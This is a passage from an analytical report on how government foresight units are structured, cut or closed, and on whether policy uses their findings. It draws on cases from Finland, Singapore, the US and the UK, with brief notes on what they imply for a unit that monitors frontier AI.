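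Finland's foresight system is weakest between parliament's response and the ministries' decisions. The committee can only make recommendations. The Sustainable Governance Indicators give Finland 9 out of 10 but call the effect of the prime minister's foresight unit on ministries "unclear". Meetings between innovation units and ministries are "sporadic at best", and official plans tend to assume a single future. The government had also cut a research programme linked to the cabinet's plans. Outsiders can trace what happens to a Finnish report in parliament much more easily than its effect on a ministry's budget.

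The timetable would also be a problem for monitoring AI. If the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about 34-fold during the two years of work on one Finnish report. A monitoring unit could use this route for slower-moving questions, such as which powers a regulator should have, but would need a faster one for test results.

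### Singapore's route through the centre of government

Singapore's route is shorter and stays mostly inside the administration. The Centre for Strategic Futures has been part of the prime minister's office since 2015. Its analysts look for trends and sudden changes that could affect the country. According to Maharjan, they frame their scenarios around the cabinet's priorities but keep their analysis independent.

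The centre's director also runs the strategic planning team, so its findings can reach planners directly. A network of foresight specialists from across the public service has met regularly since 2011, and the centre runs workshops to train other officials. Several ministries have their own foresight units. Prítyi and colleagues report that the finance ministry's unit has a mandate to ensure that futures work feeds into the ministry's budgeting. This link is unusually direct because it brings foresight to the officials who decide what the government can afford.

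The system lacks a public record of how the centre's findings affect decisions. The comparative studies do not describe any published reply to those findings. Prítyi and colleagues call the system "extremely successful" and credit its closeness to top decision-makers, but their account of Singapore does not identify a decision that the centre changed. The centre may well have influenced many, since advice to a prime minister is often confidential, but an outside researcher can't tell whether it has influence or only a good reputation.

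The centre has also worked in easier political conditions than most foresight units. The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the centre has never had to win over a new governing party. Its freedom to present unwelcome findings depends on leaders who understand the purpose of foresight. Another government could quickly copy the centre's structure, but it could not copy Singapore's decades of stable leadership.

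### How small the central team can be

The OECD's work with Ireland gives some idea of what links like these require in staff. Irish officials had treated foresight as a "side of the desk" activity, and the OECD worked with public sector experts there on three options:

| Option | Central staff | What the centre does | What departments need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside | One or two, part- or full-time | Runs a network and advises on methods, but takes no part in projects | Little at first |
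| On demand | Three or four | Also produces cross-government work and reviews how policies use foresight | Little at first |
| Built in | Two or three | Supports and coordinates departments' own work | A trained contact person in each department |

The OECD considers the built-in option the only one that allows a fast scenario response across government in a crisis, and sees Finland and Singapore as the closest examples. The built-in option needs fewer people at the centre than the on-demand option because departments do more of the work, but this shifts the cost to departments and may well increase it. Ireland chose a pilot that drew on both options, aiming to build foresight fully into departments later.

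These figures matter for a unit facing a minimum budget. If a central team falls from four people to two, it could still run a built-in system if departments already have trained contacts. Without them, it could only advise on methods and organise meetings. A government that expects cuts should therefore train departmental contacts while it still has the staff. Maharjan puts the typical size of a successful unit higher, at 6 to 15 professionals. Neither range allows for the engineers a frontier AI unit needs to build and run tests. Departmental contacts could help deliver and explain the unit's results, but few could replace those engineers.

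### Are most units isolated?

Maharjan writes that despite the spread of foresight units, "most remain isolated from core government decision-making processes". The brief does not define isolation, count isolated units or name one. It explains in general terms that foresight looks decades ahead while governments work to annual budgets and short electoral cycles, and it cites an earlier UN brief on rigid and divided government structures. It names units, including those in Singapore, Flanders and the European Commission, only as examples of good practice. Its support is weaker still for the claim that Finland's Committee for the Future keeps reviewing its results, because the footnote names a report but links to a Google search for the brief's own sentence.

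Maharjan may still be right. In a study of the German federal government summarised by the OECD, Priebe, Veit and Warnke found that creating units and funding their work "does not necessarily lead to proactive and forward-looking policymaking". The Sustainable Governance Indicators describe Britain's main challenge as connecting foresight to routine decisions, and Australia's foresight institutions as not yet major players. These expert judgements on particular countries support the same conclusion as the UN brief, but they do not show that it holds for "most units" worldwide.

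Of the directory's 39 executive units, 21 report to the centre of government, which is evidence against the claim if isolation means distance on an organisation chart. If it means that decision-makers seldom use the units' work, reporting lines are not enough to judge the claim. A fair test would take a full list of units, including closed ones, and look for documented use of each unit's findings over several years.

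Units with documented access can prove that somebody senior receives their findings, which an isolated unit could not. Policy Horizons can name the deputy ministers who oversee it, Finland's foresight staff can cite the parliamentary committee that answers the government's report, and GAO can cite its requests from Congress. To prove uptake, these units would also have to name a decision and show where a finding was used in it. Maharjan credits the European Commission's foresight unit with showing how its work shaped impact assessments of proposed laws, which is the right kind of evidence, but does not name an assessment.

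Early signals in technology scanning are also hard to interpret, and better access to ministers would not change that. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* reviewed 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 and highlighted this difficulty. A minister who meets the head of a monitoring unit every week may still hear about a signal that neither knows how to act on.

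## Case histories of units that were cut or closed

A senior official can close a unit that reports directly to them. The Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon team that compared American military strength with that of rivals, advised the US defence secretary directly for 51 years. In March 2025 a new defence secretary abolished it with a memo. Case histories like this one can show what a unit loses first and whether anyone replaces it, though most well-documented cases are American.

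People often describe three different outcomes as closure. In a true closure, the staff disperse, the regular output stops and no other body takes on the task. In a merger, another body takes on the task, often with some of the staff. In the third, the unit survives on a minimum budget, keeping its name or legal duties but doing only part of its former work. A unit can go through more than one of these. Israel's commission for future generations stopped work in 2006 but existed in law until parliament voted to dissolve it in December 2010, according to Ross Dawson.

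| Case | What the government cut | Stated reason | Unfinished work | Published work and data | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, US, 1995 | All funding | Waste and political bias | No clear record | Complete public archive | Nobody at first, later GAO |
| Office of Net Assessment, US, 2025 | The office, its director's post and its contracts | New priorities and efficiency | Contracts cancelled | Largely classified | Apparently a smaller office of the same name |
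| Strategic Futures Group, US, 2025 | The whole group | Political bias and neglect of its purpose | Drafted report rejected | Earlier editions already public | Nobody for long-range reports |
| Danish Board of Technology, 2012 | State core funding | Budget savings | No clear record | No clear record | A foundation of the same name |
| Finland's commissioned research programme | Money for studies tied to the cabinet's plans | Saving money | No clear record | No clear record | No known successor |
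| UK horizon scanning bodies | A centre, then a joint programme | None given | No clear record | Programme papers archived | GO-Science's current foresight team |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under a 1972 act to give its committees independent analysis of scientific and technical issues. The office started work in 1974 under a board of six senators and six representatives, drawn equally from the two parties. Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, then withdrew the office's funding and closed it in 1995.

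House Republicans called the office wasteful and hostile to their party's interests. It cost a little over US$20 million a year, and they had promised to cut Congress's own budget first. But a Republican, Amo Houghton of New York, led the attempt in the House to save it. Congress had balanced the board to keep the office out of party politics, but the new majority still saw it as the old majority's adviser.

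Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still has a statutory basis, although it has had no staff for more than 30 years. Establishing a unit by statute does not guarantee that the legislature will fund it each year.

The office's published work survived unusually well. Princeton University hosts the complete collection, and the Federation of American Scientists opened a second archive in 2008. The office started publishing electronically early, which must have made the work easier to preserve. The archived findings are no longer updated. That may be acceptable for a study of how a technology affects society, but AI capability measurements lose most of their value to policymakers soon after the last test.

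Nobody took over the office's work straight away. GAO carried out a trial technology assessment for Congress in 2002, seven years after the closure, but did not have a dedicated science team until 2019. In 2018 it opened a Center for Strategic Foresight, which Dawson lists among the world's parliamentary foresight bodies. Attempts to bring back the original office failed. In 2019 the House approved US$6 million to restart it, but the final budget did not include the money, and the National Academy of Public Administration, in a review commissioned by Congress, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead.

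Congress paid for something similar after a long gap, so it is hard to argue that it had no use for the work. Legislators seem to have been more willing to add the function to a large agency they already relied on than to fund a separate office they would have to defend every year.

### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment began work in 1973 and studied military trends 20 to 30 years ahead. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's order of 13 March 2025 reassigned its civilian staff to other "mission critical positions", sent military personnel back to their services and ended all its contracts. The order also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan a rebuilt office in line with Hegseth's priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Pentagon's spokesman also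 announced the closure and the rebuilding together, in a statement quoted by The Independent.

Cancelling the contracts probably did more immediate damage to the research than moving the staff. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that wanted the decision reversed, reported that the office had about a dozen employees and a research budget of roughly US$20 million (CNAS, 2025). With so few staff for that budget, outsiders must have done much of the work. Breaking Defense expected the cancellations to affect a number of think tanks. There is no public account of how many studies were under way or whether the contractors handed over drafts.

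The office's value is hard to judge from its old reports. The New York Times (2025) quoted the political scientist Eliot Cohen, who had written that many of its products were highly classified and that some went "to only one or two consumers". A report read only by the defence secretary could still be influential, but the office could not show its best work to the people questioning its budget.

Sources conflict on whether Hegseth rebuilt the office. Wikipedia's *Office of Net Assessment* describes it as restored with a reduced budget, citing a Washington Post report of 24 October 2025 headlined "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment". But the Department of Defense (2026) still records both the office and the director's post as abolished in a list of key officials dated July 2026. The list names no director after James Baker, whose term ended on the day of the memo.

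The two accounts can both be right. The list covers net assessment in its section on senior posts that the department abolished or reduced in rank, so a restored office under a more junior head would not need its own entry. The office probably exists again, with less money and lower standing. The old director was the principal adviser to the secretary and deputy secretary on net assessment. Losing that role could matter more than losing part of the budget, but the public record does not show whom the new office reports to, how many people it employs or what it has produced.

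### The Strategic Futures Group

The US National Intelligence Council writes joint assessments for the country's intelligence agencies. Its Strategic Futures Group produced *Global Trends*, a public report on the next 15 to 20 years, published every four or five years from 1997. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, who then led the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), announced a reorganisation of the office that eliminated the group.

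ODNI gave its reasons in a fact sheet, accusing the group of having "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for" and of pushing a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* and concluded that the draft broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

These are two separate complaints. Poor analysis would be a good reason to send a draft back, but ODNI did not publish the draft or identify the passages at fault, so outsiders can't assess the charge. A long-range report can conflict with a president's priorities without being defective, because it is partly meant to identify developments that current policy overlooks. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* recounts that former officials told The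 New York Times the draft's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Both sides therefore agree that the report's content was a reason for the closure, but disagree about whether it was biased.

Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence analyst, defended the series in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, reposted by QOSHE, pointing out that earlier editions had identified the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. This is a fair reply to the charge that the group neglected its purpose, but it doesn't show that officials used the warnings.

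The group also lost experienced people. Maria Langan-Riekhof, whom the first Trump administration had appointed to lead it in 2019, had spent 33 years in intelligence, according to TVC News' *U.S. DNI Tulsi Gabbard dismisses top intel officials to curb weaponisation*. Gabbard dismissed her before announcing the reorganisation. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that the cuts also sent staff on loan from other agencies back to their main posts and left vacancies unfilled.

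In the same announcement, ODNI called its centres for foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats redundant, but planned to move their core functions and expertise into the National Intelligence Council and another part of the office. The fact sheet contains no such plan for long-range forecasting, so on paper the Strategic Futures Group was closed rather than merged like the three centres.

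The council itself still exists, but in a weaker position. Griffin writes in *Estimating the estimators* that it moved to ODNI headquarters, that several senior staff left in June 2026, and that a new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, arrived that summer. He mentions no new long-range unit. The council was still producing assessments, including one in early 2026 that concluded a large American attack would be unlikely to remove Iran's leadership.

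The remaining public report is published yearly and looks much less far ahead. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which is required by a law Congress passed in December 2020, appeared seven months after the reorganisation. It has a section on AI but concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year". The legal requirement may have helped it survive, though a list of immediate threats is also more useful to a serving government than a report on the 2040s. For a unit that monitors AI, this suggests that a fixed reporting duty protects the report described in the law, but not necessarily the longer-range analysis behind it.

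### When another body takes over

The Flemish Parliament abolished its Society and Technology Institute from January 2013. The Flemish Institute for Technological Research took over its work and several of its employees. This preserved some of the expertise, but moved it from a body that existed to advise legislators to a research institute with many other clients.

Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld created the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation in 2001 to push for new ways of fighting, and it reported directly to him. The department dissolved it in October 2006 and divided its functions between its policy and weapons-buying offices. Dividing a function can be worse than moving it whole, because each office may assume that the other is doing the work that involves both.

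Dawson's directory includes two mergers into larger bodies. France merged its national agency for territorial planning into a new one in January 2020. Brazil closed its Special Secretariat for Strategic Affairs in January 2023 and gave long-term planning to the Ministry of Planning and Budget, which now leads a national strategy to 2050 and is setting up an observatory to monitor its implementation. In Brazil at least, the work continued in a recognisable form, but Dawson does not report how many of the old secretariat's staff moved to the ministry or whether its earlier studies informed the new strategy.

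Britain's unit also seems to have been merged, though the records are poor. The government's web page *Horizon Scanning Centre* describes a centre of excellence that ran short projects on issues 10 to 15 years ahead and trained officials in futures methods. A joint programme of GO-Science and the Cabinet Office followed, but its page, *Horizon Scanning Programme team*, now states that "This team no longer exists" and directs readers to GO-Science's Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies team. Dawson calls the current team Technology Insights, Futures and Foresight.

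Each body in this line scanned for change and helped departments build their own skills, so the function has outlasted several organisations. Without budgets or staff numbers for any of them, outsiders can't tell whether it shrank. But the formal partnership between the government's scientists and the department at the centre of government ended, and it may have been the most valuable part for getting findings to ministers.

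### Surviving with less

The best-documented American example of survival on a minimum budget is the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of major weapons before the department spends billions of dollars on them. It is not a foresight unit, but its specialists, like those at a government AI tester, assess products that powerful people want to deploy quickly.

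Congress requires the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by law, so Hegseth could not abolish it as he had the Office of Net Assessment. In May 2025 he ordered it to perform only its "core statutory function", with 30 civilian posts. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), described the office's other functions as redundant or non-essential.

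A year later, in June, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In August the Pentagon scrapped the office's public reports, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

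This sequence shows that a unit can lose staff and public reports and still claim to be doing its job. The office existed, had a director and performed its legal duty, but outsiders lost the reports they needed to judge how well it did so. That loss came 15 months after the staff cut, so anyone who checked after six months would have missed it. The timing does not prove that the staff cut caused the decision on publication, because the Pentagon may have wanted fewer public reports anyway.

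An office can also be too small to do its job even if it was never cut. The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026, according to a GAO review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The Danish Board of Technology lost its state funding in the 2012 budget. It had become known abroad for consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and writes recommendations. It continued as an independent foundation that depended on commissioned projects, including European research. The old board's main audience had been parliament, but the foundation had to work on subjects that somebody would pay for. There is little evidence of how this affected its influence in Denmark, which cannot be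 inferred from its continued work elsewhere.

The Sustainable Governance Indicators report that Finland's government, to save money, ended VN-TEAS, a programme of targeted studies that had supplied evidence for the cabinet's plans. The government kept the foresight unit in the prime minister's office, which still runs training and events and coordinates the work of ministries, which produce their own reports on the future every four years. Because the unit organises discussion, it depends on others for new evidence, but the Indicators do not attribute any missed report to the cut.

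These cases provide uneven evidence on the usual signs of a starved unit:

- Departed specialists are the easiest sign to document. GAO identified missing expertise at the weapons-testing office, and the intelligence council lost senior staff.
- An unmaintained website is easy to see and hard to interpret. As late as September 2025, the page for Britain's Horizon Scanning Centre still described it in the present tense, with no notice that it had gone. The neglected page belonged to a defunct body while its successor was active.
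- Longer gaps between reports take years to become obvious when a series is infrequent. Because *Global Trends* appeared every four or five years, a missing 2025 edition could have passed for a late one until 2026 if ODNI had not announced its decision.
- The end of new data is likely where a government cancels outside research, as in Finland and at the Office of Net Assessment, but neither case comes with a count of studies before and after.
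- Lost briefing slots are the hardest to trace. The downgrading of the Office of Net Assessment suggests one, but governments rarely publish the diaries that would confirm it.

The third sign would be much easier to read in a unit that tests AI models every month. If the unit published its testing schedule, outsiders could notice a missed measurement within weeks.

### Why governments made the cuts

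Saving money is the most common official reason for cutting or closing a unit, but it is often the weakest one when the unit is small. The New York Times put the cost of the Office of Net Assessment at between US$10 million and US$20 million a year. The Independent reported that Senator Chuck Grassley, a long-standing critic of the office, claimed closing it would save more than US$20 million. Even US$20 million is only about 0.002% of a defence budget of roughly US$850 billion. The department also kept the staff, so most of the saving had to come from contracts, and rebuilding the office would have used up some of it.

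Grassley's complaint was about value. He wrote to Hegseth in February 2025 that the office was not performing its mission, and asked for its net assessments since 2007 and a decade of contracts. This is a reasonable demand of any publicly funded unit. The New York Times partly defended the office, saying it took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to do and that sometimes had no tangible or immediate result. Defenders of any unit can always make this argument, however, and it would be more convincing with a list of decisions the research had informed.

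Money explains even less in the case of the Strategic Futures Group. ODNI (2025) announced that the whole reorganisation would save more than US$700 million a year. Its fact sheet gave savings for only four bodies, totalling US$86 million, or about 12% of the overall figure, and the Strategic Futures Group was not one of them. The size of ODNI's staff cut is also uncertain. ODNI promised a reduction of "over 40%" in its announcement and "nearly 50%" in the fact sheet, while Axios' figures, from nearly 2,000 people to about 1,300, amount to 35%.

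The claimed saving at the weapons-testing office was much larger, at US$300 million a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, replied that the cuts put oversight of about US$74.5 billion in spending at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). One year's saving is 0.4% of that sum, so it would be cancelled out if weaker testing let the same share go to weapons that don't work. Neither side has shown how much waste the office used to prevent.

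Political disagreement is clearest in the case of *Global Trends*, because ODNI itself cited the conflict with the president's priorities. The timing of the series made such a conflict more likely. Dawson notes that the report served to inform incoming administrations, so analysts drafted much of it under one president and delivered it to the next. OTA had a similar problem when its clients changed after an election. The role of politics in the closure of the Office of Net Assessment is more debatable. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, argues that the closure was at least partly political and moved the Pentagon's attention towards short-term priorities. Hegseth's plan to rebuild the office is consistent with this, but also with a sincere wish to make the work more useful.

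Duplication explains mergers better than it explains closures. If two bodies do the same work, the government should be able to name the one that will continue. ODNI did so for its three centres but not for the Strategic Futures Group, and Congress had no other office like OTA in 1995. GAO found that staff at the weapons-testing office could not handle the remaining work, which suggests that the cuts went beyond redundant functions.

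Weak demand is hard to rule out as a cause in any of these cases. Most of the public defence of the Office of Net Assessment came from think tanks and former officials. This is poor evidence that few people in government read its reports, because serving officers and civil servants could hardly criticise the defence secretary in public. OTA's supporters in Congress were free to defend it and did, but it still closed. User support probably helps a unit most when the people deciding its budget are undecided.

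### Why these cases give no survival rate

Researchers know about these units largely because they were cut or closed. A unit that kept its funding for 30 years produced no closure memo and little press coverage, so it is missing from the list. The share of these cases that ended in closure therefore reflects which units get written about, and can't be used to estimate how often units close.

The same US administration closed the Office of Net Assessment in March 2025, cut the weapons-testing office that May and eliminated the Strategic Futures Group that August. These cases are better treated as one political event than as three independent tests of how durable such bodies are.

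Eight cases would be too few to reliably estimate how often foresight units close, even if they had been chosen at random. If four of eight randomly chosen units had closed, the 95% confidence interval for the true closure rate would run from about 16% to 84%, so closure could be either uncommon or the usual outcome.

The count would also depend on how closure is defined. The Office of Net Assessment counts as closed if the test is an order to disband it, but not if the test is whether an office of that name existed a year later. Israel's commission ended in 2006 or 2010, depending on the definition. The Danish board could be described as losing its public role or as successfully changing its business model. To calculate a meaningful rate, researchers would have to choose a group of units at a fixed date, follow all of them, and record their staff, budgets and outputs every year. They could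 not rely on existing lists, which can be out of date. In September 2026, more than a year after Gabbard eliminated the group that wrote *Global Trends*, Dawson's directory still listed the National Intelligence Council as producing it.

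## Evaluations of whether policy used the findings

When governments threatened to close foresight units, few of the units' defenders could list decisions that the work had informed. Evaluators have tried to compile such lists, mostly for British programmes, with limited success. GO-Science hired the School of International Futures to study how other governments had built up their foresight work. According to the School's report, *Developing foresight ecosystems*, even GO-Science found little evidence on the impact of foresight.

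### Four ways to trace influence

Evaluators count readers, ask officials whether they used the findings, search policy documents for citations, or reconstruct how a government reached one decision. These methods are listed from weakest to strongest at distinguishing use of the findings from mere exposure to them.

Counts of readers or web mentions show only that people could have come across a report. *From flood science to flood policy* (Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues, 2013) counted references to several reports from Foresight, GO-Science's long-running programme of studies. Google returned 33,800 results for a report on infectious diseases and 12,300 for one on flooding. In databases of scientific literature, however, the flooding report had 81 citations and the infectious diseases report had five. The ranking depends on what the evaluator counts, and neither measure shows what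 ministers did with the reports.

Asking officials can uncover uses that no document mentions, but people forget, and many are polite about work they helped with. For *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (2008), Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler therefore checked researchers' claims with the supposed users. One researcher told them that the Department for Transport had built a project's scenarios into its business planning, but they could not find anyone there to confirm it.

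A citation in a policy document is better evidence because it has a date and anyone can see what the department took from the report. It may still be decoration. One of Penning-Rowsell and colleagues' respondents thought that people quoted the flooding report more for its authority than as a basis for new policy. A missing citation proves even less, since departments often don't show their sources. The problem is common enough that the charity Sense about Science scored 94 policies from 12 departments on how openly they showed their evidence, as described in Nuffield Foundation's *How transparent is government in sharing evidence behind policies?*

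To reconstruct a decision, an evaluator works backwards from it, asking what officials planned before they saw the finding, what changed in the drafts afterwards, and what else happened in the meantime. This takes time and access to internal papers, and several explanations may still be plausible.

It helps to use more than one method, if only because the results can conflict. In Dunleavy and colleagues' survey, respondents gave Foresight's impact on charities and campaign groups a joint-lowest score of 3.3 out of 7. Yet the web searches showed that these groups were among those that referred to the reports most often. Most respondents were academics, who may not have known this.

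### Two reviews of UK horizon scanning

The Cabinet Office's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012) examined how British government departments used horizon scanning. The cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, commissioned the review, and Jon Day, a senior official, led it. It draws on workshops, questionnaires and meetings with officials and scanners, but its main text does not say how many people took part.

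Day concluded that Britain had enough resources for scanning but used the results poorly. Analysts often set their own tasks without much idea of how the work might be used, and their reports were long and rarely covered the implications for policy. Scans that a department had commissioned for its own objectives had more influence than those that cut across departments. Day recommended that the cabinet secretary champion the work, supported by a group of department heads and a secretariat of three or four people from existing resources.

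These are plausible diagnoses from people who knew the system, but the review does not trace any scan to a decision. One of Day's stated assumptions was that scanning is valuable if somebody uses it and otherwise "a wasted resource". His definition of horizon scanning, which GO-Science still used in *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025), covers only issues "beyond the Parliamentary term". Taken literally, it would exclude most of what a frontier AI unit has to report.

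The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee then examined the programme that followed Day's review. The committee's chair, Andrew Miller, called it "little more than an echo chamber for Government views", according to UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014). He objected mainly that its new bodies consisted entirely of civil servants. The committee reported only 10 months after the launch, so it could judge the programme's design but little of its effect on policy.

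The committee thought GO-Science's Foresight team had historically had little impact on policy largely because it was outside the Cabinet Office. Its location might explain a low average, but not why some projects had much more influence than others. Foresight published its reports on flooding and the electromagnetic spectrum in the same month, April 2004, from the same place in government. Dunleavy and colleagues rated the flooding project among the most influential of the eight they studied and the spectrum project as the least influential.

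The government's reply, the Cabinet Office's *Horizon scanning* (2014), pointed to a new web presence, plans for regular blog posts and the merger of two central teams. These steps made the work easier to find. The minister Oliver Letwin had promised the committee that the government would "pack up and go home" if the programme didn't work. SOIF's *Will the UK Government’s new Horizon Scanning programme work?* suggested watching what departments did differently after reading a report, which is a better test than the existence of a web page.

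Someone outside the team should probably apply that test. One witness told the Science and Technology Committee that the people doing the scanning were the "least able to judge" whether the work was going in the right direction.

### Eight Foresight projects

Evaluators have studied Foresight more closely than any other British programme of this kind. Its first cycle, in the 1990s, cost more than £6 million in staff time and consultancy, according to a UK Parliament briefing, and outsiders probably contributed unpaid work worth more than that. The programme began by setting research priorities and building networks, and later turned to separate projects for departments. *Assessing the impact of the UK's evolving national foresight programme* (Georghiou, Keenan and Miles, 2010) traces this change and questions how far the programme had responded to evaluations.

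The fullest evaluation is by Dunleavy and colleagues at the London School of Economics. Foresight itself commissioned the study, which was confidential at first. The team held 50 interviews, ran an online survey, and coded web and press references to eight projects completed since 2002.

They found that two projects, on flooding and obesity, had consistent, major impacts. They rated two more, on infectious diseases and on brain science and addiction, as having major but uneven impacts. Three others had moderate impacts in some sectors, and the spectrum project had low or uncertain impacts.

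The brain science project's rating was based largely on how often other bodies referred to it, and the evaluators struggled to find anything specific that it had changed. If a project counts only when evaluators could name a change in government and find officials to support the claim, three of the eight pass: flooding, obesity and infectious diseases. About half of the survey's respondents agreed that the Foresight model worked well, and only one in 10 disagreed.

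The government gave a more favourable account, telling the committee in written evidence that Foresight's infectious diseases report and the follow-up work had played "a pivotal role" in a £55 million investment in diagnostic technology. In 2008 Dunleavy and colleagues had described a smaller effect that was easier to check. Government laboratories for plant and animal diseases had started working together and developed a handheld testing device. The larger investment could be a later result of the same project. But the government didn't say what it would have spent without the project, and a list of successes can't show how often Foresight reports have any effect.

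### The flooding report

The evidence on *Future Flooding* comes closest to a full account of how policy used a report's findings. The report estimated flood losses up to the 2080s under four scenarios, and the cost of limiting them. Less than a year later the environment department, Defra, published a new flood strategy, *Making Space for Water*. Dunleavy and colleagues asked officials which parts of the strategy had come from Foresight, and three or four of them, without prompting, named the scale of investment required. One official put the report's significance at "30 to 40 per cent". This figure is a guess, but it is more useful than praise because it allows for other influences.

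The effect on spending is harder to establish. Dunleavy and colleagues give several inconsistent figures for the increase in the flood budget. Treasury figures quoted by Penning-Rowsell and colleagues show a rise from £600 million in 2007-08 to £800 million in 2010-11, and the Treasury cited the Foresight report when it announced them. None of the people Dunleavy and colleagues interviewed thought the report alone had secured the money.

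One interviewee also described the results as "deliberately confusing in the way they were presented", to avoid alarming the Treasury. This may have helped get the report considered, but it would be bad practice for a unit whose warnings have to be understood within days.

Penning-Rowsell and colleagues evaluated the project seven years after it ended. Two Oxford researchers who had not worked on it wrote to 23 key figures and organisations, received 15 replies, and examined 37 documents that cited the report. The paper is less independent than this suggests, because its authors include the lead author of the flooding report and another co-author drafted the response from a government advisory committee. They also set a low bar by counting it as favourable impact if key opinion formers agreed that the results were rigorous, relevant and useful.

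Even so, they found that the report gave the change in flood policy legitimacy and momentum but did not create it. A 1993 strategy had already called for a more strategic approach, senior officials tacitly favoured one, and serious floods in 2000 had put the subject in the news. Sir John Harman, who chaired the Environment Agency at the time, made the most precise claim about the report's effect. He said that without it, changes already under way inside the agency would have taken much longer to reach practice. For AI, where capabilities can change within months, bringing decisions forward may be the effect that matters most.

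### Defra's weak signals

Most foresight work never gets an evaluation this thorough, and outsiders have to rely on a short official account. *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025), which the firm Andthen wrote for Defra, is an example. Scanners covering every region of the world collected weak signals daily and wrote up six of them each fortnight. The team also published two reports on emerging trends and one on global trends that have lasted decades or longer. The account makes four claims about the work's impact.

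| Claim | What it establishes | What would show a changed decision |
|---|---|---|
| 556 Defra staff engaged with the materials | The work reached people in the department | Which teams they belonged to, what each was deciding and what it did next |
| Presentations, briefings and workshops engaged over 500 people inside and outside Defra | The team delivered its findings in person | Participants' plans before the session and some months later |
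| Various policy teams used the insight to inform "analysis and dialogue" | The findings entered some discussions, if the claim is right | A named policy, with drafts from before and after |
| Defra has a system for continuing the work | The department can repeat the exercise | A later scan that led a named official to act |

The figure of 556 is hard to interpret because the account does not define engagement, which might mean anything from opening a web page to spending a day in a workshop. The account also does not give the number of people who could have engaged, and some of the 556 may be among the 500 or more in the second claim.

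Only the claim about policy teams describes use of the findings. It doesn't specify a team or policy, so nobody outside Defra can check it. The findings could also have informed "dialogue" without changing any decision.

Suppose a scan described a new crop disease and Defra then moved £2 million of research money to study it. To show that the scan influenced the decision, the department would need its research plan from before the scan and a minute or email in which an official used the finding. It would also have to rule out that its plant scientists had already asked for the money. Defra could collect much of this evidence with little effort, because the team already labels each scan as information, an opportunity or risk, or a possible research priority. After six months, someone could check what had happened to the scans labelled as possible research priorities.

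### Checking warnings against what arrived

Health-technology scanning services warn health systems about new drugs and devices before they reach the market. In England, the NIHR Innovation Observatory tells NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service, about medicines that may need an appraisal. Evaluators can compare these warnings with what arrived, which is rarely possible with broad scenarios, because a medicine either gets its licence or doesn't, on a known date.

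The comparison needs at least two measures. If a service names 50 drugs as likely to get a licence within three years and 40 do, 80% of its warnings were correct. If 60 new drugs got licences in that period, the service caught only two-thirds of them. A service can raise the first figure by warning only about near-certainties, but this lowers the second. The evaluator should also record how much notice each warning gave, since a correct warning a week before launch leaves no time to plan a budget.

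Public bodies can ignore correct warnings and act on estimates that turn out to be wrong. A senior official told Dunleavy and colleagues that controlling flood risk would probably cost twice what Foresight had predicted, yet the prediction had helped to change policy.

A frontier AI unit could keep the same kind of record if it made dated predictions, for example that a model would complete a particular simulated network attack by a given month. AISI's trend line can't be scored this way while AISI says it is not a forecast. Units that scan for new drugs also have an easier task, because medicines go through years of trials before they can be sold and AI models go through no comparable public process before release.

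### Factors linked to uptake

Evaluators often link the use of findings to a named customer, good timing, a senior sponsor and repeated contact with officials. The best attempt to test such factors is the Government Office for Science's *A review of the Council for Science and Technology* (2021). The council is a group of experts that advises the prime minister by letter. It is not a foresight unit, but it has the same problem of getting its advice used.

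Mairead Ryan, a doctoral student on placement at GO-Science, chose three letters from 2016 to 2018 whose recommendations had varied in success, and interviewed 24 people who had worked on or received the letters. She compared recommendations that the government enacted with those it didn't, sometimes within the same letter. The comparisons within a letter are a strength of the design because the recommendations share the same author, recipient and date.

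Ryan found eight factors that distinguished the successful recommendations:

- enough staff support
- a clear aim
- awareness of what government was already doing
- trust built through contact with officials
- specific wording
- actions within the government's power
- follow-up after the letter
- a clear owner for the work

With eight factors and three letters, many explanations fit the results equally well. The interviewees also knew which recommendations had succeeded, which may have affected how they remembered the process. Policy officials were less likely to take part than people from GO-Science or the council. Ryan says she could not assign causality, partly because most of the relevant policy documents cited their sources poorly.

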